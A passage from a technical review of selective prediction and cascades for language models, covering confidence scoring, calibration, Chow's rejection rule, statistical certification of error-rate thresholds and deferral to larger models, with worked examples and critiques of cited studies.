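Automatic marking counted some correct answers as errors because their wording differed from the reference answer. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and corrected the marks, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA barely changed.

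The selector also ranked answers better on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without further training, raising the AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787. But its probabilities were too high there. At the 0.65 threshold, at most 35% of the kept answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were.

Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving zero for "I don't know". Averaged over the two thresholds, the best of four versions kept 27.6% of its TriviaQA answers with a 22.1% error rate, compared with 30.9% and 14.5% for the selector. The differences between versions varied with the random seed. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, and the three selector runs took 1.9 hours.

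This selector predicts whether the small model is right. A cascade can also learn to predict where the larger model would do better.

### Gatekeeper

Another way to change the order is to make the small model less confident on its own errors. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *Gatekeeper*, start with a small model that can already do the task and fine-tune it with this loss:

loss = α × (1/N) × Σ over right predictions of [−ln p(correct class)] + (1 − α) × (1/N) × Σ over wrong predictions of [ln C − entropy]

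Here N is the number of examples in the batch, C is the number of classes, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. The first sum pushes confidence up on correct predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all classes when it is wrong.

With four classes, a wrong prediction adds 1.22 to the second sum if its confidence is 0.97 and each other class gets 0.01, but only 0.05 if its confidence is 0.40 and each other class gets 0.20. A right prediction adds 0.03 to the first sum at a confidence of 0.97 and 0.92 at 0.40. A small α puts more weight on confident errors.

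The second sum uses the correct label only to identify wrong predictions. It doesn't make the correct class more likely than the other classes, so the model does not learn from its mistakes in the usual way. Flattening the probabilities on hard examples can also turn correct predictions on similar examples into wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues found this trade-off in image classifiers, language models and models that combine images with text. Lower values of α separated right predictions from wrong ones better but generally reduced the small model's accuracy, which was often highest without Gatekeeper. In the language model tests, where Gemma 2B deferred to Gemma 7B, Gatekeeper beat two simpler methods that changed the prompt. One told the model to respond with low confidence when uncertain, and the other told it to answer "N". The model often did not follow either instruction.

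Gatekeeper measures success by a deferral score, which is 0 for deferral at random and 1 for a small model that defers exactly its mistakes. Its method improved this score by a factor of up to 2 on TinyImageNet, a set of small images, and up to 10 on ARC, the science questions. These ratios are hard to interpret, because a tenfold improvement could mean a rise from 0.03 to 0.30.

The deferral score also leaves out part of the cost. What counts as perfect depends on the small model's accuracy, so the score can rise while the cascade gets worse. If the small model has accuracy s, the large one has accuracy l, and the deferral score is d, the definitions give

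average accuracy of the cascade = (s + l)/2 + d × s × (l − s)/2

where the average is over all deferral rates from 0% to 100%. Take a large model with 90% accuracy and a small one with 60% accuracy and a deferral score of 0.5. The average is 79.5%. If fine-tuning raises the deferral score to 0.7 but lowers the small model's accuracy to 50%, the average falls to 77.0%. If accuracy falls only to 58%, the average rises to 80.5%.

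An operator should therefore choose α by the accuracy of the whole cascade at the planned deferral rate. Losing accuracy on hard questions doesn't make the cascade less accurate if the system would have deferred them anyway, so Gatekeeper suits a weak model that will keep only a small share of its answers. Free text is harder because the loss compares each token with a reference text, so it can lower confidence in a correct answer that uses different words.

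### Preference training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. They often start with example responses and then use preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two responses. This can make the model's answers more uniform, and confidence scores based on sampling depend on variety among those answers.

Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, and for 40% of the questions all ten fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of those questions, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. On all 790, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599 and semantic entropy had 0.548. Token entropy did better and needs much less compute because it uses only one answer, but its AUROC is still weak.

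The loss of variety came from training after the text-prediction stage. On 200 of the questions, the share whose sampled answers all fell into a single group was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. It was only 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. This fits the results of Phillips and colleagues, in which semantic entropy beat the probe for a Llama model and lost to it for a Qwen model. Raising the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens also lowered the share for Qwen3-14B, from 32% to 8% in a test on 50 questions.

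Liu studied a model with published versions from each training stage and found that average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after training on examples, and to 0.776 after preference training. We can't tell from a lower average whether the scores rank answers differently, or from the AUROC of 0.599, which comes from a different family of models. Even without labels, an operator can check how often repeated answers all agree, and if they nearly always do, sampling wastes money.

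### Distillation, and a lower average confidence

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied a form in which the teacher is the same model given extra help, such as the correct solution. This help can justify the teacher's near-certainty, but the student learns to express the same certainty without the help.

Zhang and colleagues tested two distillation methods on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two tasks. Average stated confidence rose in all eight cases, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed. This contradicts their argument that distillation makes overconfidence worse. On science questions, one method raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%.

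For rejection, the bigger problem is that scores cluster near the top of the scale. On a tool-use task, the same method raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence to 0.996, although about a third of its answers were wrong. With an average that high, at most 4% of the answers can have a confidence of 0.90 or lower.

To reduce the student's overconfidence, Zhang and colleagues have it attempt each training question several times, then train it to state the share of successful attempts as its confidence. On the science questions, this cut the distilled Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 0.972 to 0.382, somewhat below its accuracy of about 50%.

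That fall could reflect a much better ranking or no improvement in ranking at all. The targets differ from question to question, so if a student learned them perfectly, its confidence on each question would match its real chance of being right. But a student that learned only the average target would also become much less overconfident. The Brier score doesn't separate these two cases either, because a constant confidence of 0.49 would have been enough to reduce it from 0.477 to 0.25.

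Their measure of ranking is the probability that a right answer has a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.307 on the science questions, but its ranking was not necessarily worse than chance, because AUROC would add half the share of tied pairs. A constant confidence scores 0 on the strict measure and random numbers without ties score 0.5, yet both have an AUROC of 0.5. Breaking ties at random can therefore raise the strict measure from 0.307 to nearly 0.5. Only a value above 0.5 on the strict measure guarantees that the scores rank answers better than chance.

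The same check applies to the smallest models. Zhang and colleagues extend their tests to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At 0.6 billion, as at 8 billion, a lower average confidence doesn't show that a threshold will work better. If a model's confidence changed from a constant 1.0 to a constant 0.3, it might seem much less overconfident, but a threshold still couldn't separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

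## Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold from the number of answers that people can review, from the highest acceptable error rate, or from the costs of errors and rejections. Each route asks something different of the scores:

| Starting point | How to find the threshold | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers that people can review | Reject the lowest scores, up to that number | Scores in a useful order |
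| Highest acceptable error rate | Test thresholds on labelled answers | A useful order and labels |
| Cost of an error and of a rejection | Keep an answer if its chance of being right is high enough | Calibrated probabilities |

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best rule has the same form in all three cases. The rule keeps the inputs with the lowest expected error, rejects those with the highest, and, where necessary, chooses at random among inputs exactly at the threshold. Any score that ranks inputs by expected error is enough to apply it. The cost threshold depends only on the costs, while the other two also depend on the mix of inputs, so the operator needs data to find them.

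### A fixed coverage

Suppose reviewers can check 800 of every 1,000 answers. The operator collects the model's scores on a sample of unlabeled inputs and sets the threshold so that 20% of the scores reach it. In the worked example, this threshold is 0.99. The operator still needs labels or calibrated scores to estimate how often the answers kept without review are wrong.

If reviewers can check only 600 of 1,000 answers, the system has to keep 400, but the available thresholds keep either 200 or 500. It can keep all 200 easy answers and each of the 300 medium ones with a probability of two-thirds. About 65% of the kept answers will then be right.

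A fixed threshold also controls coverage only on average. If 1,000 independent inputs arrive each day and an average of 20% reach the threshold, an average of 800 go to reviewers. The daily number has a standard deviation of about 13 and exceeds 800 on nearly half of all days. When answers can wait until the end of the day, the system can instead sort that day's scores and send the lowest 800 to the reviewers.

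### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost d. If an answer has a probability q of being right, keeping it costs 1 − q on average and rejecting it costs d. Keeping it is therefore at least as cheap when

q ≥ 1 − d

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). If an error costs $10 and a review costs $3, d is 0.3 and the system should keep answers that are at least 70% likely to be right. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) shows that with common training losses such as cross-entropy, a new rejection cost changes only the threshold, so the model doesn't need to be retrained.

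With d = 0.3, the possible decisions in the worked example cost:

| Answers kept | Errors | Rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Easy and medium | 200 | 500 | 350 |
| Easy only | 20 | 800 | 260 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |

The raw scores are all 0.90 or higher, so an operator who applies the 70% threshold to them keeps every answer, at a cost of 600. That is twice the cost of rejecting every answer. The correct probabilities are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20. Applying the same threshold to these keeps only the easy answers and brings the cost down to 260, which is only 40 less than rejecting every answer.

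The operator doesn't need to know d exactly. Keeping only the easy answers gives the lowest loss for any d between 0.1 and 0.6. Below 0.1 the system should reject everything, and above 0.6 it should keep the medium answers too.

An operator with labelled answers doesn't need calibration here, because the raw scores are enough to fill in the cost table.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule can fail to give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes separate thresholds related to the classes, which worked better on remote-sensing images. The history and chemistry questions from earlier show how this can help. With d = 0.3, the best single threshold on the raw scores rejects all 400 answers, for a total loss of 120. With a separate threshold for each subject, the system can keep the 100 chemistry answers with a score of 0.80, of which 90 are right, and reject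 the rest, which reduces the loss to 100.

### What calibrated values add

Calibrated scores let an operator set a threshold before collecting any labels from the new setting. The ICLR Blogposts article on calibrated probabilities gives the example of a bank that uses predicted default probabilities to decide on loans. If, for example, a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $900, the bank breaks even at a 10% chance of default and can refuse any loan above that. The bank will turn down profitable loans if the model overstates the risk, and lend at a loss if the model understates it.

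Costs can also vary between inputs. Suppose that a wrong answer about a drug dose costs ten times as much as one about opening hours, and that a review costs 0.3 times as much as an error about opening hours. The system should then keep an answer about opening hours if it is at least 70% likely to be correct, and an answer about a dose if it is at least 97% likely to be correct. It can apply both thresholds immediately if its probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise, the operator needs enough labelled answers of each kind to find two thresholds for the uncalibrated scores.

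Calibrated values also give error estimates without new labels. The expected number of errors among the kept answers is the sum of 1 − p over those answers, where p is the calibrated probability that an answer is correct. Suppose a new batch of 1,000 answers has 400 with a probability of 0.90, 300 with 0.40 and 300 with 0.20. Keeping the top group should give 40 errors, and keeping the top two should give 40 + 180 = 220. Chow derived a similar relation in 1970, which gives the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Calibrating the scores still requires labeled answers, and the estimates hold only while accuracy at each score stays the same.

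If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected loss under Chow's rule is never higher than that of keeping everything or rejecting everything, because the rule picks the action with the lower expected loss at each value. For example, with d = 0.3, it rejects every answer from the model that always outputs 0.40, for a total loss of 300. Calibration prevents the extra loss that the overconfident scores caused, but the further reduction from 300 to 260 comes from how the scores rank the answers.

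### Why temperature scaling may not be enough

An operator who wants calibrated values from a weak model has to choose the recalibration method with care. Temperature scaling of a single confidence c only divides its log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), by a positive number T. If c is above one half, its log-odds are positive and stay positive, so the new confidence is also above one half. Now suppose that every answer has a confidence above one half but the model is right less than half the time. The average confidence will exceed the accuracy at every temperature, and Shen shows that

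ECE ≥ average confidence − accuracy > ½ − accuracy

For the model in the worked example, the ECE can't go below 0.10. At T = 100, its three scores become 0.511, 0.507 and 0.505. With ten bins of equal width, all three fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0.107. This understates the miscalibration, because the easy questions now have a confidence of 0.51 but an accuracy of 90%. With d = 0.3, Chow's rule would reject every question, including these.

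Platt scaling adds a constant:

new log-odds = a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

A negative b can move a confidence from above one half to below it. Fitting the worked example gives an a of about 1.48 and a b of about −4.67, and the scores become 0.89, 0.42 and 0.19. These are close to the true accuracies, and Chow's rule now keeps the easy answers and rejects the others.

Shen's small models often had this problem. For eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the best temperature was 100, the highest value allowed. Gemma3-1B's ECE on the science questions was 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Shen reports that the ECE after temperature scaling was within one percentage point of the limit, ½ − accuracy, in all eight cases, but by the paper's own accuracy and ECE figures, this was true of only five. The other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above the limit.

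The limit doesn't apply to temperature scaling of a full set of class probabilities. As the temperature T rises, the top probability among C classes approaches 1/C, so with four options it can fall to nearly 25%. Scaling can therefore bring a model's average confidence down to match an accuracy of 40%, though it may change how the model's answers rank by confidence.

### An error limit is not a minimum probability

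With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.9 keeps only answers that each have at least a 90% chance of being correct, so accuracy among the kept answers is usually higher than the roughly 90% Shen describes. For example, if calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a threshold of 0.8 gives 90% accuracy.

A limit on the average error rate therefore lets the system keep more answers than a minimum probability does. In the worked example, a 70% minimum keeps the 200 easy answers, which have a 10% error rate. A 30% limit on the average error rate also allows about 133 of the medium answers, chosen at random, although only 40% of them are right. With d = 0.3, keeping the larger set gives a total cost of 300, the same as rejecting everything. An operator who knows the costs should set the threshold from them. An error limit makes more sense when a contract or regulation specifies one.

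### Why the observed error rate is too optimistic

If an operator picks the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate on labelled answers is below the limit, the true error rate may easily be above it. This is partly because any sample can contain too few errors by chance. Searching across thresholds makes the problem worse, since the operator picks one because its observed error rate was low enough.

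Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often this goes wrong. Language models judged which of two summaries was better, and the target was 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. The researchers set thresholds on 500 labelled examples, tested them on the remaining data, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits:

| How the threshold was set | Runs that met the target |
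|---|---|
| GPT-4's confidence taken at face value, with a threshold of 0.90 | 42.0% |
| Observed agreement, GPT-4 | 47.5% |
| Observed agreement, Mistral-7B | 54.7% |
| Observed agreement, GPT-3.5 | 79.0% |
| Statistical test, cascade of all three models | 90.8% |

The test was designed to succeed in at least 90% of runs. It used a cascade, while the other rows show results for single models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, the success rates for observed agreement are about what one would expect from thresholds chosen to pass only narrowly. Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds by the observed error rate. When they used Ministral 8B's entropy scores on biomedical questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the strictest targets.

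### The Clopper–Pearson limit

A safer method leaves a margin for luck. Suppose that a threshold, fixed in advance, keeps n labelled answers and k of them are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would happen with probability δ:

P(at most k errors in n answers, if the error rate is U) = δ

If the true error rate were higher than U, so few errors would be even less likely. The limit therefore falls below the true rate in at most a share δ of samples, provided that the labelled answers are independent and come from the same source as future inputs. With no errors, the formula is simply

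U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 200 labelled examples, 20% coverage and δ = 0.05, only the 40 kept answers count towards the limit, because the rejected ones contain no information about errors among the kept ones. If none of the 40 is wrong, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%, so even no errors in 40 answers isn't enough to certify a 5% error rate. With four errors, the number expected from the easy questions in the worked example, the observed rate is 10% and the limit is 21.4%.

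Even if none of the kept answers is wrong, the operator needs at least 14 of them to certify an error rate limit of 20%, 29 for 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. At 20% coverage, getting 299 kept answers takes about 1,500 labelled ones. If 5% of the kept answers are wrong, certifying a 10% limit takes around 120 kept answers instead of 29, or 600 labels. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, as it is for the easy questions, no amount of labelling will reliably certify a 10% limit.

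Once the threshold is fixed, the operator can save labels by sampling only from answers above it, so that all 200 labels count toward the error estimate. The upper limit on the error rate is then 1.5% with no errors and about 14% with 20 errors. The same observed rate in a sample of 40, which is 4 errors, gives a limit of 21.4%. This approach works well when review capacity has already determined the threshold.

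### The price of trying several thresholds

Each test has a chance δ of passing a threshold that it should have failed, so trying many thresholds gives luck more opportunities. A simple correction divides δ by K, the number of candidates. The chance that any of the K limits is wrong is then at most K × δ/K = δ, whichever threshold the operator picks. For 40 kept answers and δ = 0.05, the correction has a large effect:

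| Errors among 40 | 1 threshold | 3 thresholds | 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

Comparing several confidence scores on the same labels adds candidates. With nine scores and 20 thresholds for each, K is 180, and the limit for 40 answers without an error rises to 18.5%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves this guarantee for a list of thresholds chosen before anyone sees which answers are right. The proof uses the scores only to order the answers, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. Shen adds that the same labelled answers can be used for both Platt scaling and the test, because Platt scaling applies an increasing function, which leaves the candidate sets unchanged. This doesn't hold for isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide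 which scores to merge.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a smaller correction. It finds the threshold by binary search, so with 200 labelled examples it tests only eight candidates and divides δ by 8. The labels determine which candidates the search tests, but the smaller correction is still safe if the true error rate never falls as the threshold is lowered. A weak model that makes many confident errors may not meet this condition.

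Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, which applies the full δ to each threshold without dividing it among them. The operator tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure and uses the last one that passed. The procedure can select a threshold that breaks the limit only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the thresholds loosen, as Kotte (2026) also notes in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*.

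The sequence has to start at a threshold that keeps enough labelled answers, or the first test will fail. For a 10% error limit with δ = 0.05, a threshold that keeps fewer than 29 can't pass even if all of them are correct. Testing also has to stop at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou say their experiments use fixed-sequence testing, but their algorithm continues after a failure and returns the loosest threshold that passes. Because the algorithm also tests every threshold at the full δ, their proof doesn't cover the results.

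### Certificates for small models

Shen applied the Clopper–Pearson limit to the eleven small models' stated confidence, with 200 labelled questions per task, δ = 0.05 and a correction for the number of distinct confidence values. With a 20% error limit, three of the 22 combinations of model and task received a certified threshold:

| Model and questions | Errors with every answer kept | Certified coverage | Errors among kept answers |
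|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Two of the three certificates went to models that already met the limit without rejecting any predictions. An operator could have established that these models were accurate on these questions without using confidence scores. Only the TruthfulQA certificate depended on confidence, and that model was just 1.5 percentage points over the limit before rejecting any predictions. No model with less than 50% accuracy received a certificate.

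With so few labels, chance can also affect whether a model receives a certificate. Gemma3-12B had a 10.8% error rate on the science questions, lower than Qwen2.5-7B's, but it received no certificate. With 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold that keeps all 200 labelled answers can be certified at a 20% error limit only if 24 or fewer are wrong. A model with Gemma3-12B's error rate would fail that test about one time in four.

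With a 10% limit, none of the 22 combinations passed. To pass with all 200 answers kept, a model could make at most eight errors (4%), but even the most accurate model was wrong on 8.2% of the science questions. A threshold could still meet the limit, as Qwen2.5-14B did with every answer kept, but 200 labels were too few to confirm it.

Kotte found a similar pattern in 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With limits of 20% or lower, three statistical bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 of them. In most of the certified combinations, the size of the error varied little between inputs. One example was extracting data in JSON format, where the average error was about 3% and the system didn't need to reject anything. But Kotte's sequences of thresholds may start at one that keeps only 20 labelled answers, which is too few for any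 of the three bounds to certify a 20% limit even when every answer is right. Some of the failures to certify may therefore be due to the starting threshold rather than the scores.

Better confidence scores can give more useful results. Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy from ten samples per question. Vicuna-13B was wrong on 34.7% of a set of common-sense questions. With thresholds set by the Clopper–Pearson method, it answered 64.6% of the questions under a 20% error limit and 13.2% under a 10% limit, with average test error rates of 18.5% and 7.1%. The missing correction makes these thresholds somewhat too lenient, but the model could not have met either limit without its confidence score.

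The choice of bound also affects whether a threshold can be found. Hoeffding's bound, which is simpler than Clopper–Pearson, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. For 40 answers with no errors, it gives 19.4%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 7.2%. On TriviaQA with a 5% limit, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold in any of 100 random splits for six of Dong and Shinnou's seven models, while Clopper–Pearson yielded one in every split for four of the seven. Clopper–Pearson works only when each answer is either right or wrong, so tasks with partial credit, like some of Kotte's, need other bounds.

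A certificate is least trustworthy when the procedure rarely issues one. The procedure is guaranteed to certify a bad threshold in at most a fraction δ of all samples, including those where it certifies nothing. This guarantee can hold even if every certificate issued is wrong, as happens when every threshold is slightly over the limit. With a 5% limit, Dong and Shinnou's method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits of the common-sense questions, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. Part of the excess arises because each split divides the same pool of questions, so a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more for the test half. An operator who obtains a certificate only after several failed attempts with other prompts or scores should check the threshold on newly labelled answers before relying on it.

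## Deferring to a stronger model

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejected answer. With deferral, the penalty depends on the stronger model's answer. A question that the small model will probably get wrong is worth deferring only if the stronger model has a good chance of getting it right.

### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for a cascade of two fixed models. Let q₁(x) be the small model's chance of being right on input x, and q₂(x) the large model's. An error costs 1, and a call to the large model costs c on the same scale. The expected cost of each action is then:

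- keep the small model's answer: 1 − q₁(x)
- defer to the large model: 1 − q₂(x) + c

Deferring costs less when

q₂(x) − q₁(x) > c

The small model's running cost doesn't affect the decision, because the system has already paid it by then. If an error costs $1 and a call to the large model costs 12 cents, the system should defer only when the large model is more than 12 percentage points more likely to be right than the small one. An operator with a fixed number of calls instead of a price should spend them on the inputs where the large model's probability of being right exceeds the small model's by the most. Chow's rule is the special case where the large model is always right, since setting q₂ to 1 gives q₁ < 1 − c.

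The small model's confidence leads to the same choices as q₁ − q₂ if both rank the inputs in the same order. In the simplest case, the large model is equally accurate on every input. It can also be less accurate on inputs that are hard for the small model, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the small model's.

In the running example, suppose one large model answers 95% of the questions correctly in each of the three groups. A second large model is right on 95% of the easy questions, 85% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones.

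| Questions | Small model right | Even large model right | Gain from deferring | Uneven large model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 180 | 190 | 10 | 190 | 10 |
| 300 medium | 120 | 285 | 165 | 255 | 135 |
| 500 hard | 100 | 475 | 375 | 150 | 50 |

With the even model, deferring the 500 hard questions raises the number of correct answers from 400 to 775, and no other choice of 500 questions would do better. With the uneven model, the same deferrals give only 450. Deferring the 300 medium questions instead gives 535 and takes 200 fewer calls. Deferring 500 questions at random would give about 498, so here choosing them by the small model's confidence is worse than choosing at random. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold that defers the medium questions also defers the hard ones, which have lower scores.

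### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted classes

Jitkrittum and colleagues produced failures of this kind with image classifiers. In one test, the small model had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the larger model had trained on every dog image but a varying fraction of the other images. When that fraction was 100%, deferring based on the small model's confidence worked about as well as a rule that compared both models' confidences. When it was 4% or 2%, deferring this way did clearly worse, because it sent many images without dogs to a larger model that had trained on few such images.

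Comparing both confidences requires running the large model on every input, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. The researchers therefore trained a very small network to predict the benefit of deferring from the small model's class probabilities. In one version, the training target is 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. Training it takes labelled examples that both models have answered. Such learned rules beat confidence in the dog test and in two others:

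- **Noisy labels.** The researchers gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Both models did equally badly on those classes, so deferring such images wasted calls. The small model's confidence was low there and led to many deferrals, while the learned rules avoided them.
- **Shifted class frequencies.** In the training data, 50 or 75 of the classes had only a tenth as many images as the rest, but all classes were equally common in the test. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, and the learned rule sent more of those images to it.

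Without noise or a shift, the learned rules gained little or nothing. They can also overfit. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the non-dog images, one learned rule worked well on its training data but poorly on new images, even though its network was tiny.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. For each budget, Bouchard chose the best pair from a pool of eight models and measured its gain in accuracy over the best single model at that budget. Two of the scores used the same inputs, numerical representations of the question and the answer. One predicted whether the current model was right, and the other predicted the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one.

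| Questions | Best of five token-probability scores | Trained to predict correctness | Trained to predict the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Predicting the difference worked better than predicting correctness on four of the five sets, as expected from the optimal rule. But an untrained token-probability score beat both on MMLU and SimpleQA, so a learned rule is worth using only if it does better on new labelled data. The token-probability column slightly overstates that score's performance because it shows the best of five scores on the test questions. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model rarely helped, and never by more than 0.43 points on average.

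### Shared difficulty

Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a score gains over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates:

average gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models, and AUROC₁ is the usual error-detection AUROC. AUROC₂ measures how well the same small-model score separates the *large* model's right answers from its wrong ones.

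For the even large model in the example, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 0.24 × 0.271, or 6.5 percentage points. The uneven large model answers 595 questions correctly, and the small model's score predicts the uneven model's errors with an AUROC₂ of 0.82. The average gain is 0.065 − 0.077, or −1.2 percentage points. The small model's score has an AUROC₁ of 0.77 in both cases.

Real pairs of models usually fall between these two cases. In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) found that the confidence of Llama3 8B on MMLU also predicted the errors of the 70B and 405B versions, although the larger models' accuracy fell less on the difficult questions. Deferral still helps with such pairs, but less than the small model's AUROC suggests. In Bouchard's simulations, deferral based on scores with an AUROC₁ of 0.90 gained 3.2 to 5.7 points over random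 deferral when the scores reflected only the first model's own errors, but between −1.8 and 2.0 points when they mainly reflected difficulty that the models shared.

Shared errors also make it hard for a cascade to beat its own large model. It can only do so by keeping answers that the small model gets right and the large one would get wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheap judge on six sets of comparisons, where its confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70. The best cascade for each set kept at most 14 answers of this kind. The judges' shared errors were most common among the cheap judge's most confident verdicts, which a cascade keeps.

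Before building anything, an operator can estimate how much deferral could help by running both models on the same labelled inputs and counting the cases where only one is right. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, the large model was right and the small one wrong on 37 of 1,218 prompts, while the reverse happened on 100, so even perfect deferral could add only 3.0 points to the small model's accuracy. Deferring the least confident 10% raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, too small a change to rule out chance, and a learned deferral rule did no better.

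A second model can sometimes help even when it is weaker overall. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that started with the most accurate model. For three types of error, results were best when this model handed its least confident 20% to 30% of cases to a second model. For another type, every deferral rate tested made the results worse.

### What a cascade costs

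Every input in a cascade incurs the small model's cost, and each deferred input incurs the large model's as well. If these costs are s and l per input, and the system defers a share e of inputs, the average cost is s + e × l. This is less than the cost of always using the large model when

e < 1 − s/l

If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the cascade saves money only if it defers fewer than 90% of inputs.

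A weak small model can easily push the deferral rate close to that limit. Suppose the operator of the running example has the even large model and accepts 93% accuracy, 2 points less than that model gives. Deferring only the hard questions doesn't reach 93%, but deferring the medium ones too gives 940 correct answers at a deferral rate of 80%. At a cost ratio of one tenth, the cascade costs 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 times as much as the large model alone. It would lose money if the small model cost more than a fifth as much as the large one.

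Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, derives how far a better score could improve matters. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two models' error rates and δ the extra error that the operator accepts. If the large model is equally accurate on every input, the lowest deferral rate that meets the target is

- with a perfect score: (E₁ − E₂ − δ) / (1 − E₂)
- with a useless score: 1 − δ / (E₁ − E₂)

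For the running example, these rates are 56% and 96%. If running the small model cost more than 44% as much as running the large one, no score could make this cascade cheaper than using the large model alone. If the small model were right 60% of the time instead of 40%, a perfect score would need to defer only 35% of inputs. These figures can be too optimistic for real pairs of models, because the large model is often less accurate on deferred inputs than on inputs overall.

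When errors are expensive, the money saved on model calls may not matter much. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared three cascades that ended in Qwen3 235B-A22B. Leaving aside response time, using that model alone was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. The best of the three cascades started with Llama3.3 405B, even though that model did worse than Llama3.3 70B when each was used alone. How well a model performs alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing the first model in a cascade.

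### A study of school mathematics

Burleigh's simulation for Khan Academy compared three pairs of models on the same 2,100 marking decisions. The decisions came from 1,200 conversations about four high-school problems, and three experts had judged each decision. Burleigh used Cohen's kappa to measure the models' agreement with the experts' majority, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold did this for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa.

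| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4-nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Different confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Small model's accuracy | 91.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Small model's kappa | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Large model's kappa | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Cascade's kappa | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
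| Cascade minus large model (95% interval) | −0.017 (−0.039 to 0.005) | −0.007 (−0.020 to 0.005) | −0.026 (−0.042 to −0.010) |
| Share of the gap closed | 53% | 92% | 61% |
| Deferral rate | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Cost saving | 76% | 49% | 81% |
| Reduction in median response time | 61% | 64% | 82% |

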